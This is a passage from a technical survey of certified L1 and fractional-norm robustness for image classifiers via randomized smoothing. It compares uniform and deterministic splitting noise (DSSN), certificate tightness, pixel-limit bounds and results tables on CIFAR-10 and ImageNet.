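| Noisy value z under uniform noise | Matching value under splitting noise |
|---|---|
| Below 1 − λ | (z + λ)/2 |
| Between 1 − λ and λ | 1/2 |
| Above λ | (z − λ + 1)/2 |

For example, when λ = 1.5, a noisy value of −1 means that the original was at most 0.5, since the noise can't subtract more than 1.5. The rule converts −1 into 0.25, which under splitting noise means that the cut was at 0.5 and the original was not above it. So −1 and 0.25 give the base classifier the same information. Noisy values from −0.5 to 1.5 all become ½, and they make up two-thirds of the values the base classifier receives.

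Applying this rule to every value of an image with independent uniform noise gives exactly the same distribution of images as splitting noise with independent cuts. The rule loses no information about the original image, so a perfect base classifier would do equally well with either kind of noise. Any difference in practice must come from how easily a network learns to use the images. A network trained with splitting noise only has to learn to ignore one number instead of a wide range.

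This difference matters most when the noise is strong. Levine and Feizi compared uniform noise with independent splitting noise on CIFAR-10, using random sampling for both. The two performed similarly at medium noise levels, where most of DSSN's gain came from computing the votes exactly. At high noise levels, splitting noise did much better.

They then tried to close the gap by placing a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of the classifier. They trained one type of denoiser to reproduce the clean pixel values and another to make an existing classifier give the same outputs as on clean images. In a third experiment, they trained a new classifier on noisy images passed through a denoiser of the first type. The gap remained at noise levels of 2.0 and above in all three experiments. They suggest that uniform noise may be harder to learn for the denoiser too. The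 experiments don't show why, but they suggest that extra network layers are a poor substitute for converting the noise directly.

### How tight the bound is

The bound on how fast vote shares can change is tight. For λ of at least ½, suppose a base classifier returns class B whenever the first noisy value is above ½, and class A otherwise. If the first value of the image is 0, class B gets no votes. If an attacker raises it to 1, every cut between 0 and 1 produces a vote for class B, so its share rises to 1/(2λ). The L1 change is 1, so this is the largest increase the bound allows. Levine and Feizi prove that a classifier that reaches the bound exists for every λ and every way of linking the cuts.

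The certified radius is not always tight, as Levine and Feizi show for the case where every pixel value has the same cut. With λ = 2, the gray image accounts for three-quarters of the vote. If p is 0.8, at least 0.55 of that 0.8 must come from the gray image, and no attacker can change those votes. The classifier therefore gives the same answer for every possible image, but the formula certifies a radius of only 1.2.

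In this example, the formula starts to understate the true radius at 1, the furthest a single pixel value can move. Beyond that, an attacker has to change several values, and the union bound is exact only if each change affects different noisy images. Suppose λ = 1 and an attacker turns both values of an image with two black values white. The union bound allows every noisy image to change, but only half do with a shared cut, and three-quarters with independent cuts. With offsets of 0 and 1, for every s_base exactly one of the two values changes, so every noisy image changes and the bound is exact.

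Real images have thousands of values with different offsets, so an attacker can usually find values that each affect an almost entirely separate set of noisy images. This leaves little room to certify a larger radius for DSSN from p alone.

### What the method requires

DSSN works only for bounded, quantized inputs. The version with random cuts also assumes bounded inputs (Levine and Feizi, 2022), though any bounded range can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store bounded, quantized values, so an attacker who saves an altered image as such a file has to keep its values on the same grid. But DSSN's guarantee doesn't cover changes that leave the grid, such as arbitrary decimal numbers fed straight into the program.

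A finer grid also makes the method slower, because the number of evaluations is proportional to q. Images with 65,536 levels per value would need about 113,500 evaluations at σ = 0.5, more than the 100,000 that sampling usually takes.

The offsets must stay the same for as long as the classifier is in use. The proof compares the votes on two images under the same set of cuts, and new offsets would define a new classifier whose answers the old certificate does not cover. Storing the seed of the random number generator is enough to reproduce the offsets, and Levine and Feizi's released code takes this seed as a setting in both training and certification. Training draws a new random s_base each time an image is passed to the network, but the offsets never change. They don't need to be secret, since the guarantee holds against an attacker who knows them.

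The base classifier must also return the same class whenever it receives the same noisy image. Voráček and Hein describe a program that breaks ordinary smoothing by returning one class for its first million calls and another after that. Such a program would produce false certificates under DSSN too, because the votes on an altered image could differ even when the noisy images are identical.

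## Certified L1 accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most published L1 results follow an experimental design that Yang and colleagues adapted from Cohen and colleagues. Yang and colleagues trained networks at several noise levels for each type of noise. They used 64 noisy copies of each test image to choose a class and 100,000 more to certify it, with a failure probability of 0.001. They trained a 40-layer Wide ResNet for 120 epochs on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for 30 epochs on ImageNet. Levine and Feizi copied these settings for DSSN and retrained the uniform-noise networks, so their comparison changes only the noise and the certificate.

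Levine and Feizi certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 500 ImageNet images, the same ones that Cohen and colleagues used. An accuracy near 50 percent has a margin of error of about four percentage points with 500 images and one point with 10,000. Retraining also changes the results a little. Levine and Feizi had to guess the batch size for their uniform-noise networks, because Yang and colleagues' paper gives 128 but their code and a released network suggest it was 64. The retrained networks still came within 1.5 points of the published CIFAR-10 figures.

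The tables give certified accuracy in percent. Each figure is for the best noise level at that radius. In the CIFAR-10 table, the Laplace and uniform results are from Yang and colleagues, and the DSSN results are from Levine and Feizi.

| L1 radius (CIFAR-10) | Laplace | Uniform | Uniform, stability training | Uniform, stability training, extra unlabeled images | Uniform, stability training, pre-training | DSSN | DSSN, stability training |
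|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 | 70 | 70 | 74 | 74 | 72 | 71 |
| 1.0 | 39 | 59 | 60 | 63 | 62 | 63 | 61 |
| 1.5 | 24 | 51 | 53 | 54 | 55 | 56 | 54 |
| 2.0 | 16 | 43 | 47 | 48 | 48 | 51 | 49 |
| 2.5 | 11 | 33 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 47 | 45 |
| 3.0 | 7 | 27 | 39 | 38 | 40 | 43 | 43 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 22 | 35 | 34 | 37 | 38 | 39 |
| 4.0 | 3 | 18 | 28 | 31 | 33 | 34 | 36 |

The ImageNet figures are all from Yang and colleagues:

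| L1 radius (ImageNet) | Laplace | Uniform | Uniform, stability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 | 55 | 60 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 49 | 55 |
| 1.5 | 31 | 46 | 51 |
| 2.0 | 26 | 42 | 48 |
| 2.5 | 22 | 37 | 45 |
| 3.0 | 19 | 33 | 43 |
| 3.5 | 17 | 28 | 41 |
| 4.0 | 14 | 25 | 39 |

DSSN has no column in the ImageNet table because Levine and Feizi published those results only as graphs. They tested noise levels of 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5, and DSSN did better than uniform noise at all three, with and without stability training.

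### Laplace and uniform noise

Uniform noise leads at every radius on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, its lead grows from 9 percentage points at radius 0.5 to 27 points at 1.5 and 2.0. On ImageNet, it grows from 7 points to 16 at radius 2.0.

The lead over Laplace noise shrinks again at larger radii on CIFAR-10, but only because Laplace noise's certified accuracy is already too low to fall much further. With ten classes, a classifier that always predicts the same one has 10 percent certified accuracy at every radius, because no attack can change its answer. Laplace noise scores below 10 percent from radius 3.0 onward. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, such a classifier would score 0.1 percent, so a certified accuracy of 14 percent at radius 4.0 is far above that baseline.

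The comparison is less even at large radii because Yang and colleagues tested uniform noise up to σ = 3.5 but Laplace noise only up to σ = 1.5. A Laplace radius of 4 requires a p of 0.988 at σ = 1.5 but only 0.90 at σ = 3.5, although the wider noise would also make the images harder to classify. Wider Laplace noise might therefore have done better at radii of 3 or 4. The difference in tested ranges is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, because uniform noise did best there at σ = 1.0 in Levine and Feizi's rerun, which is within the range for both types of noise.

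Yang and colleagues also compared networks with the same accuracy on noisy training images. At radius 0.25, uniform noise still gave higher certified accuracy than Gaussian or Laplace noise, except when training accuracy was very close to 100 percent. The radius formulas predict this, because uniform noise gives the largest radius only when p is below about 0.93.

Other groups' results agree fairly well with these. In 2026, Lin and colleagues used Laplace and uniform noise as baselines, with the tight certificate for each. On ImageNet, they report accuracies of 47.1 percent for Laplace noise and 53.6 percent for uniform noise at radius 0.5, and 18.2 and 30.8 percent at radius 3.0. Both baselines are within five percentage points of the table at every radius up to 3.0. For Laplace noise at radius 1.5, Zhang and colleagues had found 33 percent, compared with 31 percent in the table.

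Certified accuracy falls more slowly on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 as the radius grows. With uniform noise and ordinary training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 15 points higher than on ImageNet at radius 0.5 but 7 points lower at radius 4.0, even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. This is probably because neighboring pixels in a larger image carry similar information, so a network can average away more of the noise.

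### How training changes the results

Training on noisy copies of each image, the basic method, is almost essential in practice. In Lin and colleagues' baselines for uniform noise, ImageNet networks trained only on clean images had a certified accuracy of 5.7 percent at radius 0.5, compared with 53.6 percent for networks trained with noise.

Stability training uses the clean image x and a noisy copy x + δ together. It minimizes

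−log f_y(x) + γ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)),

where f(x) is the network's set of class probabilities and f_y(x) is the probability it gives to the correct class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and γ sets how much that difference counts. The network thus learns the class from the clean image, and learns to give the noisy copy the same answer. Yang and colleagues used γ = 6.

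On ImageNet, stability training raised certified accuracy with uniform noise by 5 points at radius 0.5 and by 14 points at radius 4.0. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference at small radii but added 10 to 13 points from radius 2.5 onward.

Levine and Feizi's rerun suggests how this happens. At radius 4.0, uniform noise did best with σ = 3.5 under ordinary training and σ = 2.5 under stability training. Certifying an image at that radius requires a p of only 0.83 with the wider noise, but 0.96 with the narrower noise. Stability training made the votes consistent enough for the narrower noise to work, and that noise hid less of the image. Ordinary accuracy was also higher, at 57.5 percent instead of 53.4 percent. At radius 0.5, both training methods did best with σ = 0.5, and stability training raised certified accuracy by only half a point while lowering ordinary accuracy from 84.0 to 78.8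 percent.

Yang and colleagues also considered two other training methods. One averages the network's outputs over several noisy copies of an image before comparing them with the correct class, which was slower and no better. The other trains the network on images altered to fool the smoothed classifier. Stability training tended to give the best results of the four methods. For Laplace noise, Yang and colleagues' networks trained on noisy images alone matched the results Teng, Lee and Yuan had obtained earlier with adversarial training.

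Two ways of using more training data also raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. One pre-trained the network on a reduced-size version of ImageNet, then replaced its last layer and continued training on CIFAR-10. The other added 500,000 images labeled by a network trained on CIFAR-10. Each method added 4 points at radius 0.5 to the certified accuracy achieved with stability training. Pre-training also added 5 points at radius 4.0, but neither method added more than 2 points between radii of 1.5 and 3.5.

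Levine and Feizi did not try extra data with DSSN. Even without it, DSSN did better from radius 1.5 onward than uniform noise with extra data. At radius 0.5, uniform noise with extra data was ahead by about 2 points.

### What the best noise level hides

Each row can come from a different noise level, so the results in a column may not all come from one network. The DSSN network that certified 72 percent of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 used σ = 0.75. Its certified radius can't exceed λ, which is 1.30 at that noise level, so its certified accuracy at radius 1.5 is zero. Certifying larger radii requires a different network, with lower ordinary accuracy.

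Levine and Feizi report the noise level and ordinary accuracy behind each result. These are some of their CIFAR-10 figures without stability training:

| L1 radius | Uniform: σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | DSSN: σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 84.0% | 70.5% | 0.75 | 81.5% | 72.3% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 78.7% | 58.4% | 1.25 | 77.9% | 63.1% |
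| 2.0 | 1.75 | 73.1% | 43.2% | 3.0 | 68.0% | 51.3% |
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 62.5% | 26.0% | 3.5 | 65.4% | 42.7% |
| 4.0 | 3.5 | 53.4% | 17.1% | 3.5 | 65.4% | 33.6% |

A CIFAR-10 network trained without noise can classify over 95 percent of images correctly. A network that certifies a third of the images at radius 4.0 misclassifies another 30 percent that an ordinary network would get right.

The ordinary accuracies of the two methods are also measured slightly differently. The DSSN figure is exact, while the figure for uniform noise is the share of images for which a vote over 64 random copies gave the correct class. With so few copies, the result can be wrong when the vote is close.

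Choosing the best noise level on the same images used for the final score also slightly inflates the results. This hardly matters on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 images and differences of several points, but it could matter for small differences among the ImageNet results.

### Where DSSN's advantage comes from

The fairest comparison uses the better training method for each type of noise, and in it DSSN's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is higher than that of uniform noise by 1.2 points at radius 0.5, 4.3 points at 2.0 and 9.3 points at 4.0. At radius 4.0, both did best with stability training, which gave certified accuracies of 36.5 percent for DSSN and 27.1 percent for uniform noise. DSSN's ordinary accuracy was slightly lower, at 55.0 percent compared with 57.5 percent. Without stability training, DSSN's lead at that radius would be 16.5 points, so much of its apparent advantage depends on how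 the networks were trained.

DSSN differs from uniform noise in how it represents the noisy image and counts the votes. Levine and Feizi's tests of SSN with independent cuts showed that exact vote counting accounts for most of DSSN's gain at medium noise levels, and the simpler representation accounts for most of it at high levels. The effect of the representation is visible in the table above. Both networks behind the results at radius 4.0 use σ = 3.5, but the DSSN network's ordinary accuracy is 12 points higher. Uniform noise, independent SSN and DSSN performed almost equally at the lowest noise level (σ = 0.15), and with stability training, uniform noise did slightly better than DSSN.

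Levine and Feizi attribute the gain at medium noise to removing estimation error, but 100,000 samples already estimate p closely. At σ = 0.5, sampling error reduces the radius by less than 0.01, too little to change many results. More of the gain probably comes from computing the runner-up's share exactly, which lets DSSN certify images on which the winner has less than half the vote. DSSN networks also see the same few hundred patterns of cuts in training and testing, which could make the images easier to learn. The experiments do not separate these possibilities.

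On ImageNet, exact votes helped less, especially at high noise levels. This is surprising because the losing votes are likely to be spread over many of the 1,000 classes, which should make the runner-up's exact share more useful. Levine and Feizi report the difference without explaining it.

The denoiser experiments show that certified accuracy can be misleading on its own. At σ = 3.5, a denoiser trained to reproduce clean pixels, combined with a classifier that was not trained on noisy images, appeared more robust at large radii with uniform noise than with splitting noise. But its ordinary accuracy with uniform noise was only about 10 percent, the same as always predicting one class.

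The choice of offsets for the cuts barely affects certified accuracy, but it did change which noise level was best. At radius 1.0, the best level was 1.25, 1.5 or 1.75, depending on the random seed. Ordinary accuracy ranged from 77.9 to 74.3 percent, although certified accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. Several noise levels give almost the same certified accuracy at a given radius, so choosing a slightly lower one may improve ordinary accuracy.

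Stability training helped DSSN much less than it helped uniform noise. It lowered DSSN's best certified accuracy by one to two percentage points at radii up to 2.5 and made no difference at 3.0. At 4.0 it raised certified accuracy by 2.8 points, but ordinary accuracy fell from 65.4 to 55.0 percent. On ImageNet, it also reduced ordinary accuracy at high noise levels. Levine and Feizi do not identify the cause.

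### Run time

DSSN's clearest practical advantage is speed. On one graphics card, it took 0.41 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 3.5, compared with 13.44 seconds for uniform noise. At these rates, the full test set takes a little over an hour with DSSN and 37 hours with uniform noise. The times differ by almost the same ratio as the number of network evaluations, which is 3,091 for DSSN and about 100,000 for uniform noise.

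DSSN's certification time is proportional to the noise level, so certifying an image at σ = 0.5 should take about 0.06 seconds. Sampling takes the same time at every noise level. At Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet speed of 110 seconds per 100,000 copies, DSSN would take about 3.4 seconds at σ = 3.5. DSSN saves time only in certification, because each noise level still needs its own network, which takes as long to train as before.

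### Noise above σ = 3.5

In the main experiments, DSSN's best results at radius 4.0 came from the widest noise tested, so wider noise might have done better still. Later results confirm this for ordinary training. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022), DSSN serves as a baseline with 2λ as high as 18, or σ = 5.2. The paper converts its L1 radii into a different measure of distance. For radii above 1, the converted figure in one set of results is simply the square of the L1 radius, so we can recover the original by taking the square root. These are the resulting L1 accuracies on CIFAR-10 at σ = 5.2:

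| L1 radius | DSSN | DSSN, stability training |
|---|---|---|
| 4.47 | 35.0% | 35.6% |
| 5.48 | 28.9% | 32.1% |
| 6.32 | 23.5% | 28.7% |
| 7.07 | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| 7.75 | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| 8.37 | 8.4% | 16.2% |

With ordinary training, the network certified more images at radius 4.47 than the σ = 3.5 network did at 4.0. Its ordinary accuracy was 60.4 percent, five points lower than that of the σ = 3.5 network. With stability training, its ordinary accuracy was 50.1 percent.

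A quarter of CIFAR-10 images thus have a certified radius of about 7, which covers turning any two black pixels white. The maximum radius at this noise level is 9, below the radius of 12 that Croce and Hein use for attacks on CIFAR-10. Certifying a radius of 12 with DSSN would require σ above 6.9 and a network that stays accurate under that much noise.

### Results since 2021

*UniCR* reports L1 improvements over Laplace noise on CIFAR-10 and over Gaussian noise on ImageNet, but does not compare its method with uniform noise or DSSN. It tested 500 images from each dataset, with only 4,000 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. Fewer copies give looser bounds on p, so its accuracies are not directly comparable with those in the tables.

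Two later papers report higher L1 accuracy. In *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, Voráček and Hein certify larger radii by using the limits on pixel values. Lin and colleagues report much higher figures for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, but these are not valid certificates because the method approximates the network without bounding the approximation error.

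For L2, much of the recent progress has come from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A diffusion model cleans the noisy image, and an ordinary classifier then labels it. Together they form the base classifier, so the usual certificate still holds. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds its base classifiers this way, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports the best L2 results at the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

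A search found no similar L1 results from 2024 to 2026. One obstacle is that diffusion models usually learn to remove Gaussian noise, while the best L1 certificates use uniform or splitting noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* found that diffusion models misestimate even Gaussian noise, which makes the denoised images differ from those the classifier was trained on. The paper improved accuracy by training the classifier to be robust to these errors. A diffusion model would probably make larger errors on uniform or splitting noise unless it was retrained for that noise. Levine and Feizi's denoisers were much simpler networks, so their disappointing results are weak evidence of how well a retrained diffusion model would do.

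## Larger radii from pixel limits, and guarantees for fractional norms

The certificates for uniform noise cover some changes that no valid image can contain. At a radius of 4, the worst case is an attacker who moves one pixel value from 0 to 4, although valid values only range from 0 to 1. In 2023, Voráček and Hein pointed out that a program can easily detect values outside this range, so a certificate need only cover changes that stay inside it. They derived new L1 formulas from this limit and report significant improvements. The formulas work for existing networks without retraining because the noise and the base classifier stay the same.

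### Why the limit enlarges the radius

This example uses the overlap of two cubes instead of the published formulas. Suppose independent uniform noise has a half-width λ of 1 and an attacker has an L1 budget of 1.6. With no limit on pixel values, the attacker uses the whole budget on one value, which leaves 80 percent of the noisy copies outside the overlap. With the limit, no value can move by more than 1, so the attacker has to change at least two values to use the whole budget. Moving one by 1 and another by 0.6 leaves an overlap of (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.3) = 0.35, so 65 percent of the noisy copies fall outside it. The noisy copies can still have values outside the range, since the limit applies to the image before the noise is added.

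The attacker does best by moving as many values as possible by a full 1 and spending what remains on one more. If the budget is k + f, where k is a whole number and f is less than 1, the answer is safe as long as

(1 − 1/2λ)^k · (1 − f/2λ) > 3/2 − p.

These are the resulting radii for σ = 3.5, or λ = 6.06:

| p | Radius without the limit | Radius with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
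| 0.75 | 3.03 | 3.35 |
| 0.9 | 4.85 | 5.94 |
| 0.99 | 5.94 | 7.83 |
| 1 | 6.06 | 8.05 |

The gain grows with the radius because a larger change has to involve more values. At p = 1 the radius exceeds λ, the upper limit that led Lee and colleagues to call uniform noise inadequate. Below a radius of 1 there is no gain, because the attacker can still put the whole change into one value. There is therefore no gain for noise with σ below 0.58, since its radius never reaches 1.

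A gray pixel value of 0.5 can change by only 0.5 in either direction, so an image made entirely of such values would have a radius of 8.23 at p = 1. But an attacker needs only nine black or white values to bring the radius back down to 8.05, and many photographs have at least nine.

To certify a radius of 4 at this noise level, p must be 0.83 without the pixel limit and 0.79 with it, so images that previously had a radius of 3.53 would reach 4. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy for uniform noise is only about four percentage points higher at radius 3.5 than at 4.0. This illustration therefore suggests that the limit would raise the σ = 3.5 network's certified accuracy at radius 4 by at most about four points.

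### Gaussian and splitting noise under the same limit

Gaussian certificates can gain much more from pixel limits. No pixel can change by more than 1, so squaring the size of a pixel's change never makes it larger, and an L1 change of size r has an L2 size of at most √r. An L2 radius of 2 then covers every L1 change up to 4. With σ = 3.5, Gaussian noise reaches that radius at a p of only 0.72, which is lower than the p required with uniform noise. Gaussian noise may still not certify more images, because Yang and colleagues found that convolutional networks were much less accurate under it than under uniform noise of the same strength.

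The formula above also holds for splitting noise if the cuts are independent, because the noisy versions of two images are then identical with a probability equal to the same product. But DSSN derives all the cuts from one random number, as Levine and Feizi's guarantee allows, so the product formula would produce false certificates. In the earlier example with offsets of 0 and 1, turning both black values white changes every noisy image, whereas the formula implies that it changes only three-quarters of them.

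Since an attacker can usually find such values in a real image too, the pixel limit probably adds almost nothing to DSSN's radius.

This narrows DSSN's advantage over uniform noise but may not remove it, since DSSN networks are more accurate when the noise is strong. Voráček's *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, published the year after the work on pixel limits, still describes splitting noise as better than uniform noise for L1.

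### What a fractional distance measures

Levine and Feizi's second extension changes the measure of distance itself. The L1 and L2 norms belong to a family that raises each change to a power, adds up the results and takes the corresponding root. The power is usually written p, but to keep p for the top-class probability we will call it t:

distance = (Σ|δᵢ|^t)^(1/t).

Setting t = 1 gives the L1 norm and t = 2 gives the L2 norm. Levine and Feizi studied powers between 0 and 1, which give small changes relatively more weight. The table shows how much a change to one pixel value adds to the sum, before taking the root.

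| Change to one value | L1 | t = 1/2 | t = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 1/255 | 0.004 | 0.063 | 0.158 |
| One quarter of the range | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| The full range | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the perturbation limit lets an attacker turn one value from black to white, the attacker can instead move 255 values by one step each in L1, but only 15 with t = 1/2 and 6 with t = 1/3. As t approaches 0, every change adds the same amount to the sum, however small the change is, so the sum approaches the number of altered values, known as the L0 distance.

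Levine and Feizi describe fractional distances as a softer version of L0. The attacker can replace some pixels completely and alter others slightly, and the slight changes count for less than full replacements. They suggest that this could suit physical attacks, such as a sticker on a road sign that also slightly changes the pixels around it. Nobody had yet used fractional distances for attacks, but an optimization method published by Wang and colleagues in 2021 could find such attacks. Researchers already use these distances for clustering and image retrieval.

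Fractional distances can violate the triangle inequality. With t = 1/2, turning one black value white is a change of size 1, but turning two white is a change of size 4, which is more than the two single changes added together. The sum before the root is taken satisfies the inequality, and in this example it is 1 for each change and 2 for both. Levine and Feizi therefore prove their guarantee for the sum and take the root only at the end.

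Taking the root also makes the radii look very large. A radius of 80 with t = 1/2 corresponds to a sum of 8.9, so the guarantee covers an attacker who turns eight black values white, but not nine. A radius of 720 with t = 1/3 also covers only eight.

### Varying the spacing of the cuts

In DSSN, where cuts are spaced w apart, a change of size δ to a pixel value has probability δ/w, up to a maximum of 1, of putting a cut between the original and altered values. A fractional guarantee needs this probability to rise steeply for small changes and then flatten. Levine and Feizi achieve this by drawing w at random for each pixel value, which makes the probability an average of many capped lines with different slopes.

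Take t = 1/2 and suppose that we want a change of size δ to be separated with probability √δ. Half of the time we set w = 1, and the other half we draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and use its square as w. For a change of 0.25:

- With w = 1, a cut separates the two values a quarter of the time.
- With a random w, the spacing is 0.25 or less half the time, and a cut then always separates them. Wider spacings separate them in another quarter of all cases, for a total of three-quarters.

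The average of one-quarter and three-quarters is one-half, which is √0.25 as required.

To find the right mixture for another curve g(δ), consider its slope. Spacings smaller than δ already separate the two values with certainty, so only larger ones contribute to the slope, each in proportion to 1/w. As δ passes a given spacing, that spacing stops contributing. The slope therefore falls at a rate equal to the density of spacings at δ divided by δ, so the density must be

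−δ · g″(δ),

where g″ is the second derivative of g. A density can't be negative, so g must be concave, meaning that its slope never increases.

Levine and Feizi use g(δ) = δ^t/α, where α controls the strength of the noise. With probability 1 − 1/α, a pixel value gets no cut and the base classifier receives no information about it. Otherwise, the spacing is 1 with probability t, and with probability 1 − t it is a uniform random number raised to the power 1/t. Setting t = 1 gives ordinary splitting noise with 2λ = α.

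The rest of the proof is the same as for L1, and shows that no class's vote share can change by more than Σ|δᵢ|^t/α. With a runner-up share of p₂, the certified radius is therefore

(α(p − p₂)/2)^(1/t).

For α = 18, p = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.1, the sum can reach 5.4, which gives a radius of 29 for t = 1/2 and 157 for t = 1/3.

The base classifier now needs both ends of the piece that contains each pixel value. The midpoint determines both ends when the spacing is fixed, but when the spacing varies, a midpoint of 0.5 could come from a piece between 0.4 and 0.6 or from the entire range, which gives no information about the pixel value. Levine and Feizi therefore give the classifier two images, one containing the lower ends and the other the upper ends.

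The proof works for δ^t and for any other distance that sums concave functions of the individual changes. The function can differ from one pixel value to another.

### Keeping the vote exact

DSSN can count votes exactly because every position of a cut is equally likely, so all pixel values can cycle through the same number of outcomes together. This does not work with random spacings, because their probabilities are generally not equal or even simple fractions.

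One solution uses the same random spacing for every pixel value, counts the votes separately for each spacing and takes a weighted average. The result is exact, but the method performed poorly. It amounts to averaging several classifiers, each with its own L1 guarantee.

Levine and Feizi instead adjust the probabilities to fit a list of B equally likely outcomes, which may include repeats. Each pixel value runs through this list from its own fixed starting point, so the whole image needs B evaluations.

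In a small example, a pixel has the five levels 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, with t = 1/2, α = 1 and B = 6. The list contains a spacing of ¼ twice and a spacing of 1 in each of its four positions.

| Outcome | Cuts | Piece containing ¼ | Piece containing ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 | 1/8 to 3/8 | 3/8 to 5/8 |
| 2 | 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 | 1/8 to 3/8 | 3/8 to 5/8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 to 1 | 1/8 to 1 |
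| 4 | 3/8 | 0 to 3/8 | 3/8 to 1 |
| 5 | 5/8 | 0 to 5/8 | 0 to 5/8 |
| 6 | 7/8 | 0 to 7/8 | 0 to 7/8 |

If an attacker raises the value from ¼ to ½, three of the six outcomes change, and that fraction equals the target of √¼ = 0.5. A change of ½ alters four of the six (0.67), slightly below the target of √½ ≈ 0.71. A change of ¾ alters five (0.83), and the target is √¾ ≈ 0.87.

The guarantee remains valid as long as the probability never exceeds the target. A lower probability only gives the base classifier less information. Levine and Feizi used an optimization program to find lists that keep the probability as close to the target as possible without exceeding it. With 1,000 outcomes and α = 1, the gap was at most 0.02 for both t = 1/2 and t = 1/3.

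Experiments with the new method used 1,000α outcomes, or 18,000 evaluations per image at the highest noise level. DSSN needs 4,590 at the same α, so the new method is about four times slower, but it still uses less than a fifth of the usual 100,000 samples. Like DSSN, it gives exact certificates only for bounded, quantized data.

### Results against a converted L1 certificate

An ordinary L1 certificate already implies a fractional one. Because no pixel value can change by more than 1, raising the size of a change to a power t below 1 never makes it smaller. The sum of these powers is therefore at least the L1 norm, and an L1 radius r of at least 1 converts to a fractional radius of r^(1/t). An L1 radius of 4 becomes 16 with t = 1/2 and 64 with t = 1/3. This conversion is valid, but it gives small changes only the weight they have in L1.

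Levine and Feizi compared their method with converted DSSN certificates on CIFAR-10. They trained models for both at seven noise levels up to α = 18 and reported the best certified accuracy at each radius.

| Power t | Radius | Converted DSSN | Converted DSSN, stability training | Varied spacing | Varied spacing, stability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 | 42.7% | 41.3% | 56.7% | 55.2% |
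| 1/2 | 20 | 35.0% | 35.6% | 49.8% | 48.7% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 23.5% | 28.7% | 38.0% | 42.3% |
| 1/2 | 60 | 13.8% | 20.8% | 25.8% | 34.4% |
| 1/2 | 80 | 1.3% | 7.0% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| 1/3 | 90 | 35.0% | 35.5% | 55.7% | 54.6% |
| 1/3 | 180 | 27.9% | 31.3% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| 1/3 | 360 | 18.5% | 24.8% | 38.2% | 44.1% |
| 1/3 | 540 | 10.4% | 18.3% | 27.2% | 37.6% |
| 1/3 | 720 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 6.9% | 20.8% |

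With the better training method for each, varied spacing leads by about 14 percentage points at most radii for t = 1/2 and by 19 or 20 points for t = 1/3. We would expect the larger lead for t = 1/3, since the conversion loses more when small changes count for more. Accuracy drops sharply in the last row for each power because the highest possible radii at α = 18 are 81 and 729, so only images with a nearly unanimous vote qualify.

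The new networks were also more accurate without an attack. At α = 18 with ordinary training, this accuracy was 60.4 percent for DSSN, 70.6 percent for t = 1/2 and 74.6 percent for t = 1/3. All three leave information about only one pixel value in 18, but varied spacing often places those values in much narrower pieces, which gives the network more precise information about them. Stability training improved certified accuracy at large radii, as it did for DSSN, but reduced accuracy without an attack by about 10 points at this noise level.

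The extra accuracy comes with weaker protection against many small changes. A fractional certificate with t = 1/2 and a sum just under 9 covers one-step changes to at most 143 pixel values, while an L1 radius of 9 covers nearly 2,300. Varied spacing is therefore better only if the attacker is expected to make a few large changes.

On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi tested 500 images with t = 1/2 and published the results as graphs. One network certified many images at radii close to 80 and still had ordinary accuracy above 50 percent. The maximum radius is about the same as on CIFAR-10 because it depends on α and not on the size of the image.

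They also worked out the case where t reaches 0. The random spacings shrink to nothing, so the base classifier receives a few exact pixel values and no information about the rest. This is nearly the same as randomized ablation, their earlier L0 defense that hides randomly chosen pixels. The deterministic version was somewhat less accurate than the original but ran much faster.

The method cannot be extended to powers above 1. For L2, the probability of separating two values would have to grow with the square of the difference between them, and no mixture of spacings can make it grow at an increasing rate. Levine and Feizi left deterministic L2 certificates for networks on ImageNet as an open problem.

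## How L1 results compare with Gaussian L2 results

Most published smoothing certificates use Gaussian noise and the L2 norm, and their accuracies are often lower than L1 accuracies at the same radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 37 percent of images at an L2 radius of 1, while Yang and colleagues certified 49 percent at an L1 radius of 1 with uniform noise. But an L2 certificate protects against far more changes than an L1 certificate of the same radius, so the L2 result may have been harder to achieve.

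### Converting a radius between norms

For any change δ to an image with d values,

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂.

The L1 and L2 norms of a change are equal when it affects only one of the d input values. They differ most when every value changes by the same amount, which makes the L1 norm √d times the L2 norm. An L2 certificate of radius r therefore covers every L1 change up to r, but an L1 certificate of radius r covers L2 changes only up to r/√d. An L1 radius of 4 guarantees an L2 radius of 0.072 on CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) and 0.010 on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values).

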